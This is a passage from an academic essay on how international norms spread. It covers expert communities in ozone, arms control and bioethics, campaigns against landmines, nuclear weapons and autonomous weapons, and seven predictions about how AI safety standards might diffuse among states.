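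The events of March 1988 help separate the two explanations. Early that month DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in production. On 15 March a large scientific panel chaired by Watson reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. The prospects for substitutes could hardly have changed in three weeks, so the report probably explains the timing. But a company without substitutes might have disputed the report instead, as many coal and oil companies later disputed climate science.

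### Strategists and nuclear arms control

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same 1992 issue of International Organization as Haas's study, examines American scientists and strategists who developed a theory of arms control in the 1950s. They held that two enemies could both become safer without disarming if neither could gain by striking first. One surprising implication was that missile defenses were dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Nobody could test this theory, because two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war.

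Several of these experts took posts or advisory roles under President Kennedy, and their ideas became American policy. Soviet scientists and officials then encountered those ideas in negotiations and at the Pugwash conferences, which an international NGO of scientists had organized since 1957. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defenses. Adler concludes that a national epistemic community had created an understanding that both superpowers came to share.

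A realist would say that the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because its interests had changed. In 1967 Premier Kosygin rejected the case against missile defenses made by the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed work on an American system, and the Soviet Union then faced an expensive race that it might lose. This account explains the timing better than ten years of conversations among scientists does. It explains less well why both governments chose to limit defenses, which Kosygin had considered the least objectionable weapons.

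American participants wrote and spoke freely about what they had thought, while most Soviet records were still closed when Adler did his research. He could therefore show in detail how American officials came to accept the idea, but the claim that it also persuaded Soviet leaders depends much more on inference. The agreement lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty to build the kind of defenses considered dangerous under the original theory.

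### Officials who recruited bioethicists

Littoz-Monnet (2017), in *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource*, shows that UNESCO was the first to promote global standards in bioethics, although it had no expertise in the field and the subject lay closer to the mandates of other organizations. Its officials made up for this by recruiting outside specialists, whereas in the ozone and arms control cases the experts sought out the officials.

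Federico Mayor, a biochemist and UNESCO's Director-General, worried that the human genome would become commercial property. In 1993 UNESCO created the International Bioethics Committee, with 36 members, to examine how an international agreement might protect the genome. Member states adopted a Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in 1997 and two more declarations on bioethics in 2003 and 2005. None of the three is binding. UNESCO's officials presented bioethics as a matter of human rights, which they already had a mandate to promote under the organization's constitution.

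The Director-General chose the committee's members from governments' nominees and prepared its agenda in consultation with its leading members, although the committee looked independent. It has included four Nobel laureates. Most members have been biologists and doctors, with some lawyers and very few ethicists. A UNESCO official interviewed by Littoz-Monnet for *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics* said that the group's intellectual authority made a general agreement possible, although member states had shown little interest in one. A former president of the committee said that leaving the drafting to experts gave the issue an independent and "depoliticized" reading. UNESCO also helped create 14 national ethics committees, which then gave it allies inside member states.

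In Littoz-Monnet's *Production and uses of expertise by international bureaucracies*, experts do more for officials than inform policy. They also make a decision look well founded, turn a political dispute into a technical one, support a position the officials already hold, or protect an organization's future. Haas recognized that leaders sometimes consult experts for such reasons, but he treated this as a limit on experts' influence. For Littoz-Monnet, it is often the purpose of consulting them. Preston's *Bioethical Expertise and Government* describes a similar case, recounting Littoz-Monnet's finding that the European Commission turned to its ethics advisers when the debate on funding embryonic stem cell research reached a stalemate.

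Governments may have wanted the genome declaration more than this account suggests. News of Dolly the cloned sheep alarmed politicians in many countries in February 1997, and the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on bioethics for signature that year. The evidence that states had little interest comes from a 2014 interview with a UNESCO official, and officials have reasons to remember their own role as the leading one. In 1998 UNESCO added a second bioethics committee, made up of government representatives, which suggests that governments did not want to leave the subject to experts.

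Experts can also influence the officials who recruit them. The committee drafted all three declarations, so its members had a say in the wording even if they had no say in why UNESCO wanted a text. To show that they did more than serve the officials' aims, a researcher would need a case in which they rejected something the Director-General wanted and he gave way. A list of the eminent scientists on a drafting committee doesn't show whether they persuaded the officials or only lent credibility to what the officials already wanted.

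### Scientists' statements on genome editing

Scientists tried to restrain themselves when CRISPR, a cheap and precise way to alter DNA, made it practical to edit human embryos. Later generations could inherit such edits. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium. In December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Its organizers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. A 2017 report by the American academies was more permissive and listed conditions under which trials might be acceptable.

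In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him. He claimed that his work was consistent with the American academies' conditions. Even he apparently felt that he had to justify it, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test is a sign that a norm existed. But the norm hadn't stopped him, and there were no inspectors or penalties to enforce the scientists' statements. Several researchers abroad had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but nobody had made the plans public.

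A Chinese court in Shenzhen then sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practicing medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what he had done, but they carried no comparable punishment. An amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in 2021 made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, and the health ministry replied that it would be premature.

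A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country expressly allowed it. But the scientists' statements can't have caused most of these rules. The European convention of 1997 already prohibited changes to the genome of a person's descendants, and Britain's law on embryos dates from 1990. The US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of this kind since December 2015, the month of the summit, but a House committee had already approved the wording that summer.

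China is the best candidate for expert influence, but the scandal is a strong rival explanation. It had embarrassed the government internationally, which gave officials reason to act whatever scientists recommended. Chinese bioethicists called for stricter rules in 2019, so they may have affected what the new law covered. Showing this would require drafts of the amendment, like those Finnemore had for Lebanon, and China has not opened such files.

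The World Health Organization also appointed an expert committee after the births. In 2021 the committee recommended, among other things, an international registry of research and a way to report unethical work. Scientists have not agreed on a rule. In May 2025 three international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, but the organizers of the 2015 summit had not called for one.

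### What archives add and which cases are missing

In a statistical model, the Lebanese and Tanzanian councils would count as two similar events. According to UNESCO's files, however, Lebanese officials bargained over the text, while hardly anybody in Tanzania seemed to care. Archives can also preserve objections that officials raised only in private, which help show what a government would have done without the experts. But archives can't show how often experts succeed, and the choice of cases matters a great deal here.

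Archival studies can find experts involved in every policy they examine even if pressure from experts made adoption no more likely. Suppose experts press governments to adopt 50 policies, and governments adopt ten of them. Governments also adopt ten of another 50 policies, equally attractive, that no expert pressed for. A historian who studies the first ten adoptions will find memoranda from experts in every case. Comparing the two groups would show that the pressure had no effect, but few books examine policies that experts recommended and governments ignored. Haas's collection is better than most in this respect because it includes the whaling dispute, which the scientists lost.

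Some of UNESCO's other proposals failed. In 1963, while governments were founding science councils, its officials proposed regional research centers for Africa, which Davis counts among their overambitious plans. UNESCO also recommended computerized systems for managing research. In Africa, only Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire had adopted them by the end of 1979, both with money from the UN Development Programme. UNESCO was advising many of the same governments that had founded councils, but a council cost much less than a laboratory or a working budget system.

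Nuclear scientists had a similar experience in 1946, when Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers designed a plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The later arms control experts asked for much less, since their proposals let both sides keep their weapons.

Watson later chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, from 1997 to 2002. He again led a large group of scientists who broadly agreed about the cause of a global problem. But replacing fossil fuels was far harder than replacing CFCs, and in 2002 the United States backed another candidate for his post, which he lost. A researcher who studied only his work on ozone would overestimate what a united group of scientists can achieve.

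A better study would begin with a list of what experts asked for before anyone knew the result. UNESCO's General Conference has published its resolutions since 1946, so a researcher could list every model it urged its members to adopt and count how many governments adopted each one.

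## Campaigns to ban landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Campaigns against weapons are a harder test of whether NGOs can spread a norm than the science councils that UNESCO promoted, which cost governments little and required no army to give anything up. Campaigners against antipersonnel landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons all wanted a binding treaty, but the results have differed widely.

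The campaigns are not independent cases. The founders of the nuclear campaign modeled it on the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, later helped start the campaign against autonomous weapons.

### How the landmine campaign won a treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or comes near it. In 1992, six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, when most governments treated mines as ordinary weapons. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits making, stockpiling, transferring or using antipersonnel mines.

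Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) is the standard study of the campaign to ban landmines. Price argues that campaigners changed how governments saw their interests, and he describes four ways they did it. They publicized what surgeons and mine clearers had seen in countries such as Cambodia, which turned a military question into a humanitarian one. They built a large network of organizations. They also "grafted" the new norm onto older ones, since the laws of war already required armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, which mines can't do. Finally, they demanded that officials justify keeping mines, which reversed the burden of proof.

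The grafting is visible in the treaty's ban on use "under any circumstances," a phrase that comes directly from the treaty on chemical weapons, according to a speaker at UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). To shift the burden of proof, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a retired British brigadier to study how armies had used mines since 1940. He concluded that the mines' military value had been small compared with the harm they caused.

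The campaign also needed a different place to negotiate. Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on restrictions but not a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a treaty banning mines completely. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and stayed out of the treaty when the conference refused.

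Florini, a scholar of transnational civil society, wrote soon afterward that nobody had organized a security treaty over the objections of the major military powers before. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams shared the credit with the small and middle powers that had worked with the campaign.

The evidence that NGOs mattered is better for landmines than for most cases of norm diffusion. The campaign called for a total ban before any state had legislated one, and Belgium passed the first such law in 1995 after lobbying by Handicap International. The CCW result also shows roughly what governments would accept when every military power had to agree. But the end of the Cold War had made mines less important to many armies, and without Canada the campaign might have had no conference to attend. The campaign probably led to an earlier and stricter ban, but it could not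 have done so without governments such as Canada's.

### What states outside the treaty did

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the treaty had 162 member countries in November 2026. Ninety-four have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Destroying mines is a much stronger form of adoption than signing the treaty, since a government that changes its mind has to pay for new ones.

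Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that 35 states remain outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Campaigners say that the stigma against landmines affects these states too, and for many years the United States was their best example. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the United States had used mines only once since the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

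The treaty may not have caused all of this restraint. Congress had stopped American landmine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, although campaigners had influenced that decision too. American forces also spent much of the period occupying countries and fighting insurgents, and mines are of little use to an army that has to patrol roads civilians use.

In December 2025, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted President Biden's geographic limits on landmines and let commanders decide where to use types that later deactivate themselves. The next year's Landmine Monitor, the landmine campaign's annual report, listed the United States as "possibly" a new user, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Any restraint from stigma had therefore depended on who was president.

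Russia never showed comparable restraint and has mined Ukraine heavily since 2022. Landmine Monitor (2025) listed 12 producers outside the treaty. A year later there were 15, including Poland, which had just left the treaty. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Many of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, so the total is weak evidence of whether members obey the rules.

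Most of these figures come from the campaign, because the treaty has no permanent inspection body. Campaigners have reason to emphasize both the treaty's achievements and the dangers facing it. But they have also named member states that broke the rules, including Ukraine and Greece, which still hold stocks they should have destroyed.

### Five withdrawals and a suspension

No state had left the Ottawa Convention before 2025. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reported that in March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended withdrawal because of the threat from Russia. Finland's prime minister followed in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in late December 2025. *Five states' withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to weaken European security*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives the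 effective dates as 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland.

None of the five is bound by the treaty any longer, though the weaker CCW rules of 1996 still apply to them. Ukraine remains bound and is violating the treaty. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war with Russia, and it has since produced and used mines. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected Ukraine's claim that December. Mine Action Review, which tracks mine clearance, found that Ukraine had filed no notice of withdrawal by August 2026. Even if it had, the withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended.

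Withdrawal is good evidence of reversal because a state has to declare it, unlike a quiet failure to comply. These withdrawals also show that the treaty had changed what members did. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and now plans to start making a million new ones in 2028. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, more than a quarter of the number that all members have destroyed. Estonia, however, said in March 2025 that it had no plans to use mines.

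The withdrawals could be separate responses to a common shock, Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All five countries border Russia. But four of them announced their intention together, which suggests that each found it easier to leave alongside others. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, but it also hosted the 1997 negotiations and has long supported mine clearance, so it would probably find leaving more embarrassing. The states that left had ratified or acceded between 2003 and 2012, when few Europeans expected a war with Russia. Many people in those countries may have accepted the norm partly because following it seemed to require little sacrifice.

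The other members reacted mildly at their December 2025 meeting, expressing "regret" and calling the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, considered this too weak. Such criticism helps drive Finnemore and Sikkink's norm cascade, but it did not stop the five governments, which had already decided that having the mines was worth being criticized.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear-armed states

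The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, also presented nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, crops and hospitals. These governments and the campaigners then used the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, to avoid the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

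By the end of September 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, nor had any NATO member. The United States, Britain and France declared on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. Nearly all the parties had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining did not require them to give any up. Some have done more than sign, though. Ireland, for example, passed a law in 2019 that makes it a crime to help anyone develop or possess nuclear weapons.

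Campaigners reply that they never expected the nuclear-armed states to sign first. They want to make the weapons shameful, so that banks stop financing the companies that build them and voters in allied countries stop accepting them. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its investments in nuclear weapons makers, citing changing international attitudes. Campaigners also point out that the United States urged its NATO allies in 2016 to vote against starting negotiations, which it would have had little reason to do if a treaty would have no effect.

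That shows that American officials thought a ban might constrain their alliances, but it doesn't show that the ban has done so. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's parties, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third, in 2025. Nobody has yet shown that the treaty has reduced any state's arsenal, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's grew from roughly 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in early 2025.

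The older history of nuclear testing offers better evidence for stigma. In the 1950s scientists and parents campaigned against tests in the atmosphere after researchers found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned such tests by treaty in 1963. France and China refused to join, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, after protests and a lawsuit by Australia and New Zealand, and China stopped in 1980. Both could still test underground, however, so they gave up little by yielding to the pressure.

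In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes the broader argument that antinuclear movements helped make using nuclear weapons unthinkable to American leaders after 1945. Fear of retaliation also explains much of this restraint, but it explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The communist forces there had none, although China and the Soviet Union might still have responded.

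### Who decides that a weapon needs a campaign

Many weapons never become the target of a large campaign. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, studied why in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) and *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She mapped the links among organizations concerned with civilians in war and asked their staff why some causes gained support and others didn't. A few central organizations, such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, had great influence because other groups and governments tended to take a cause seriously once these organizations adopted it. Their staff considered how many people a new cause affected, but also who was proposing it and how it would fit their existing work, so the seriousness of the harm did not fully explain which causes gained support.

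Autonomous weapons were one of her cases. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. In 2009 a few roboticists, philosophers and other academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to seek limits on them. Established organizations initially paid little attention, partly because the subject sounded like science fiction. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in April 2013. Governments held their first CCW meeting on the subject in May 2014.

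The experts had sought attention for three years before a central organization took up their cause, and UN talks began eighteen months later. This fits Carpenter's account, but central organizations may also choose causes that governments are about to take up anyway. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons two days after the Human Rights Watch report, but officials had been preparing the policy for many months, so the report can't have caused it. Military planners and campaigners had noticed the same technology at about the same time.

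### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

After three years of informal meetings on autonomous weapons, CCW members handed the issue to a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 but not on any binding rule. Its mandate for 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature," according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*.

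Support in the General Assembly was much broader. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The United States voted yes in the first two years and no in the third. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). That was about as many as in 2023, but the demand was stronger, since the 2023 resolution had mainly asked for a report.

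The campaign saw the CCW's review conference in November 2026 as the chance to turn these votes into a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called on states to mandate negotiations there, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of that year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Under the consensus rule, one objection would have blocked it.

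The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate." *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weak result to Russia's opposition. The UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement," while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate."

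The new mandate differs slightly from the previous one. The group had been working on elements of an instrument and will now work on the instrument itself, but in both cases states left its legal force undecided. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes the simplest explanation, from Brazil's ambassador: "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority."

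Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its army relies heavily on drones, and the country had already stopped observing the mine ban. Ukraine may sincerely want limits, particularly on Russia, but supporting a future rule does not restrict its own forces in the current war. The 163 votes in the General Assembly are similarly weak evidence of what those governments would do if they had the weapons and needed them.

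### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also promoted weaker norms on military uses of AI. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its call for responsible use. The United States also issued a political declaration, which more than 50 states joined and which, like the REAIM call, does not ban any weapon.

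Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI but found little agreement that could guide what states do. Critics had complained that REAIM's call and the American declaration did not define "responsible." Sweijs and Romansky also warned of "norm signalling," a deliberate kind of decoupling that earns governments a better reputation or access to discussions.

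Even support for the wording has since declined. China did not endorse the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the final text, and the United States and China were not among them.

The clearest statement by the leading military powers covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Experts had warned for years about giving AI that control, so they may have influenced the statement. But neither leader wants to lose control of his arsenal, so both could have reached the same position without any campaign.

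### Why the results differ

The landmine, nuclear and autonomous weapons campaigns differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. It helps to add two more cases, the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests and the CCW's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which governments adopted before any army had used such lasers widely.

| Weapon or practice | Military value | Visible victims | Ease of verification | Leading military powers | Result |
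|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | Modest for most armies, higher on an exposed border | Many | Fairly easy after use, harder for hidden stocks | US, Russia and China outside | 162 parties, five withdrawals |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Almost none | Hard | Accepted a ban | More than 100 parties |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Moderate, with underground tests as a substitute | Fallout in milk and teeth | Easy | US, Soviet Union and Britain joined | Tests stopped by 1980, even by France and China |
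| Nuclear weapons | Very high for their owners | Survivors of the 1945 bombings and of tests | Hard, but possible with inspections | All nine nuclear-armed states outside | 74 parties by September 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | Few confirmed | Very hard | US, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules | No treaty, talks until 2028 |

Visible victims helped the landmine campaign, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient to persuade states to renounce a weapon. Governments banned blinding lasers when there were almost no victims, although the harm was easy to imagine. Nuclear weapons killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima and tens of thousands more in Nagasaki, but nuclear-armed states have kept them.

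Verification doesn't explain the pattern either. The landmine treaty relies on members' own reports and on campaigners, while American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's nuclear missiles when both governments wanted an agreement. Verification could be a greater obstacle for autonomous weapons, because an army could switch a drone from human control to autonomous attack with a software update, and an inspector who examined the drone beforehand might find nothing wrong.

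Military value fits the results better. States accepted bans most readily when they could do without the weapon or had a substitute. In Ukraine, software that lets a drone finish an attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot is very valuable and has no obvious substitute. But judgments of military value can change. The landmine campaign persuaded many officers that mines were less useful than they had thought, while Russia's invasion led Poland and Finland to see them as more useful. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, concludes that campaigns need high levels of policy uncertainty, resources, strategic partners and a chance to reframe the issue. The landmine campaign had all of these. The nuclear campaign had partners and a new way of framing the issue, but governments had been certain about deterrence for decades.

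The landmine and nuclear campaigns both won treaties without the leading military powers. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could therefore leave the CCW, as the landmine campaign did, and seek a treaty through the General Assembly, where they appear to have the votes. The two-year mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. If campaigners leave, they could probably get stricter rules sooner, but those rules might not bind the states most likely to use the weapons.

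## What the earlier studies predict for AI safety standards

The studies of science councils, environmental treaties and weapons bans imply fairly specific expectations for AI safety norms. Almost anything governments do could look like some form of diffusion, so each expectation needs an observation that would count against it. The time limits below are judgments based on how long earlier norms took to spread.

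### Seven predictions

1. *Strategies and declarations spread fast, even to states with no frontier developer.* Finnemore's *International organizations as teachers of norms* found that science councils spread quickly, even to countries with almost no scientists. AI safety language in the official documents of a hundred states within ten years would confirm the prediction. If only the states with frontier developers and their closest allies used it by then, the prediction would be wrong.

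2. *Enforcement lags far behind wording.* States with very bad human rights records ratified treaties about as readily as others did. The Congressional Research Service's *World Conference on Science, June 26-July 1, 1999* (1999) also noted a failure to implement many recommendations of a UN conference held twenty years earlier. The prediction holds if, five years after endorsing a duty to test models, few states have penalized a developer even where outsiders have documented violations. It fails if most of those states have passed a law and apply it.

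3. *States with more ties to INGOs and IGOs adopt sooner than equally rich states with fewer.* This comes from the event-history studies of environmental policy and science ministries. A researcher could count each state's ties in 2015, before most governments had considered AI safety, and compare states with similar incomes, AI industries and trade with the European Union. A hazard ratio clearly above 1 would confirm the prediction, and a precise estimate close to 1 would refute it. The study should count ties to INGOs and to IGOs separately, for the reason Cole gives.

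4. *States without a prized capability accept restraint before states that have it.* The nuclear ban attracted states that had no nuclear weapons and no state that did. For AI, the first governments to accept a binding halt or cap on the most capable models should be ones whose companies couldn't build them. The prediction fails if the United States or China accepts such a limit before most other states do. The nuclear powers that led the 1963 test ban are only a partial exception, since they could still test underground.

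5. *Experts matter most when they agree, officials are uncertain and experts hold government posts.* This is Haas's account. Cross's summary of later studies adds that experts do better at setting the terms of an early debate than at deciding its outcome, and better when their aims fit existing institutions. The prediction holds if testing rules follow designs that experts had already published, mainly in countries where those experts worked in government. It fails if governments adopt equally detailed rules where experts were divided or shut out.

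6. *Adoption speeds up when an IGO takes up the model and sends advisers.* UNESCO's missions suggest this, but governments that invite advisers may already want the policy. The best test would be a waiting list. Suppose thirty governments asked for help and the IGO could advise only ten, which it chose by lot. If those ten acted sooner, and their laws resembled the IGO's draft, the advisers probably mattered. If the other twenty acted just as soon, they probably didn't.

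7. *Uptake falls when leading states withdraw.* This prediction has the thinnest support. Five states left the mine ban because they feared Russia, and no leading member had left before them. When the United States quit UNESCO at the end of 1984, only Britain and Singapore followed, a year later. The prediction holds if other governments repeal laws, close testing bodies or stop enforcing within two or three years of an American or Chinese retreat. It fails if they carry on.

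The first two predictions are the easiest to meet. World polity theory and the power-based account both allow for governments that sign easy commitments and then neglect them, so a large gap between wording and enforcement wouldn't favor either. The location of the gaps would be more informative, because weak capacity would produce the widest ones in poor states, while Drezner's sham standards would appear in rich states too.

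Prediction 3 may be impossible to test for measures that are expensive to adopt. Suppose twelve states have founded testing bodies, and a study compares equal numbers of well-connected and poorly connected states. By a standard approximation, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is 2/√d, where d is the number of adoptions. With twelve adoptions, an estimated ratio of 1.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 4.7, so the data would be consistent with ties either halving or quadrupling the rate of adoption. At the same estimated ratio, the interval would exclude 1 only after about 94 adoptions. That many states may adopt strategies and declarations, but probably won't found testing bodies for frontier models.

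### Where the theories disagree about the United States and China

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country needs foreign aid. The theories' predictions differ more for these two states than for any others.

| Theory | What it expects of the two states | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| World polity | Both adopt similar wording and testing bodies, and have smaller gaps between policy and practice than poor states | Either rejects AI safety as a state's business, or both neglect their promises more than poor states do |
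| Epistemic community | They can agree where their experts agree and advise both governments | Experts on both sides agree and hold posts, officials are unsure what to do, and the governments still ignore the advice |
| Boomerang | Pressure from abroad has little effect on either | Either changes its policy after foreign governments press it at the request of INGOs |
| Norm life cycle | Other states can start a cascade without them, but the norm can't achieve its purpose until they join | Most other states refuse to move until both have joined |
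| Power-based | Each accepts only what suits its own security and companies | Either accepts a costly rule that its government and largest companies had opposed, and gets nothing in return |

Meyer and colleagues expect other bodies to act when a national government doesn't, and mention cities, schools and scout troops that took up environmentalism. In the United States, this suggests individual states would pass AI safety laws if Congress did not. Such laws would be weak evidence for the theory, though, because pressure from worried voters could produce them without any world model. Bills that borrowed their definitions from an international text would be better evidence.

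The theory's prediction for China is less clear. Meyer and colleagues themselves wrote in 1997 that Chinese policy continued a long pattern of resistance to outside "aid." Since 2017, foreign NGOs have had to register with the Chinese police, which makes a campaign like the one against landmines hard to run there. If advice from abroad influences Chinese policy, it will more likely come through scientists than activists.

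The history of nuclear weapons offers a precedent for each side. American arms control experts developed ideas that both superpowers later wrote into the ABM Treaty. Adler (1992) describes these experts as several factions with common ground against their rivals, so a community may not need full agreement to have influence. The precedent for the power-based account is the failed American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from their study of that plan that states must overcome mistrust and the fear of exploitation before regulation can work (cited in Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

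The 1946 plan would have required far more of the United States and the Soviet Union than the ABM Treaty did. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China should find it easier to agree to warn each other of accidents than to share control of frontier development. A modest agreement would not settle the dispute between the two theories, because both could explain it. A rule that slowed one country's leading companies would be a much better test.

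### A few companies in two countries

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues describe AI as having a few concentrated, well-resourced producers and many dispersed users. No case in the earlier statistical studies has this structure. Any country can have a science ministry or polluted rivers, but very few have a company that can build a frontier model.

This strengthens predictions 1 and 4, because most governments could endorse strict limits on frontier models without restricting any company of their own. It also makes the number of adopters less informative. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, a third of all states, would now be about 64 UN members, which might not include any state with a frontier developer. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that Britain and France, which both produced landmines, helped start the cascade in 1997 by deciding to support the ban. Few states could do the same for AI.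 A country that clears its own mines also protects its people whatever other countries do, but it can't protect them from a dangerous model released abroad.

Prediction 2 becomes harder to interpret. A state with no developers may issue no fines because it has no one to fine. The absence of fines there isn't decoupling, so the prediction needs testing in states that have developers, or a market large enough that foreign developers must obey local rules.

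In the countries where AI developers are based, safety standards might be easier to enforce than rules on farm chemicals or torture, because a regulator would have to inspect only a few companies, as with the producers of CFCs. Campaigners can also press companies directly, as American environmentalists did when they urged McDonald's to give up its foam packaging. If that works, companies may test their models carefully even though no norm has spread among states.

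Prediction 7 looks stronger than the UNESCO case suggests. UNESCO's science program could continue without the United States, but a testing norm without it would not cover many of the companies it targets. The developers still covered would also face competitors under fewer rules. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues warn of a race like the nuclear arms race, in which developers overlook safety to get ahead.

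Some researchers compare AI to electricity or the steam engine rather than weapons. If they are right, prediction 4 is weaker than the nuclear ban suggests. A state with no nuclear program gave up very little by joining the ban. But a state with no AI company may hope to have one later, or may expect its hospitals and factories to benefit from better models. It could therefore oppose a halt for the same reasons as a state that already has developers.

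### Technology that changes faster than treaties

Norms may be spreading faster than they used to. Finnemore and Sikkink note that women's suffrage took more than a century, while the norm against violence toward women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years. But twenty years is still long compared with the pace of AI development. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, in 2017, less than ten years ago.

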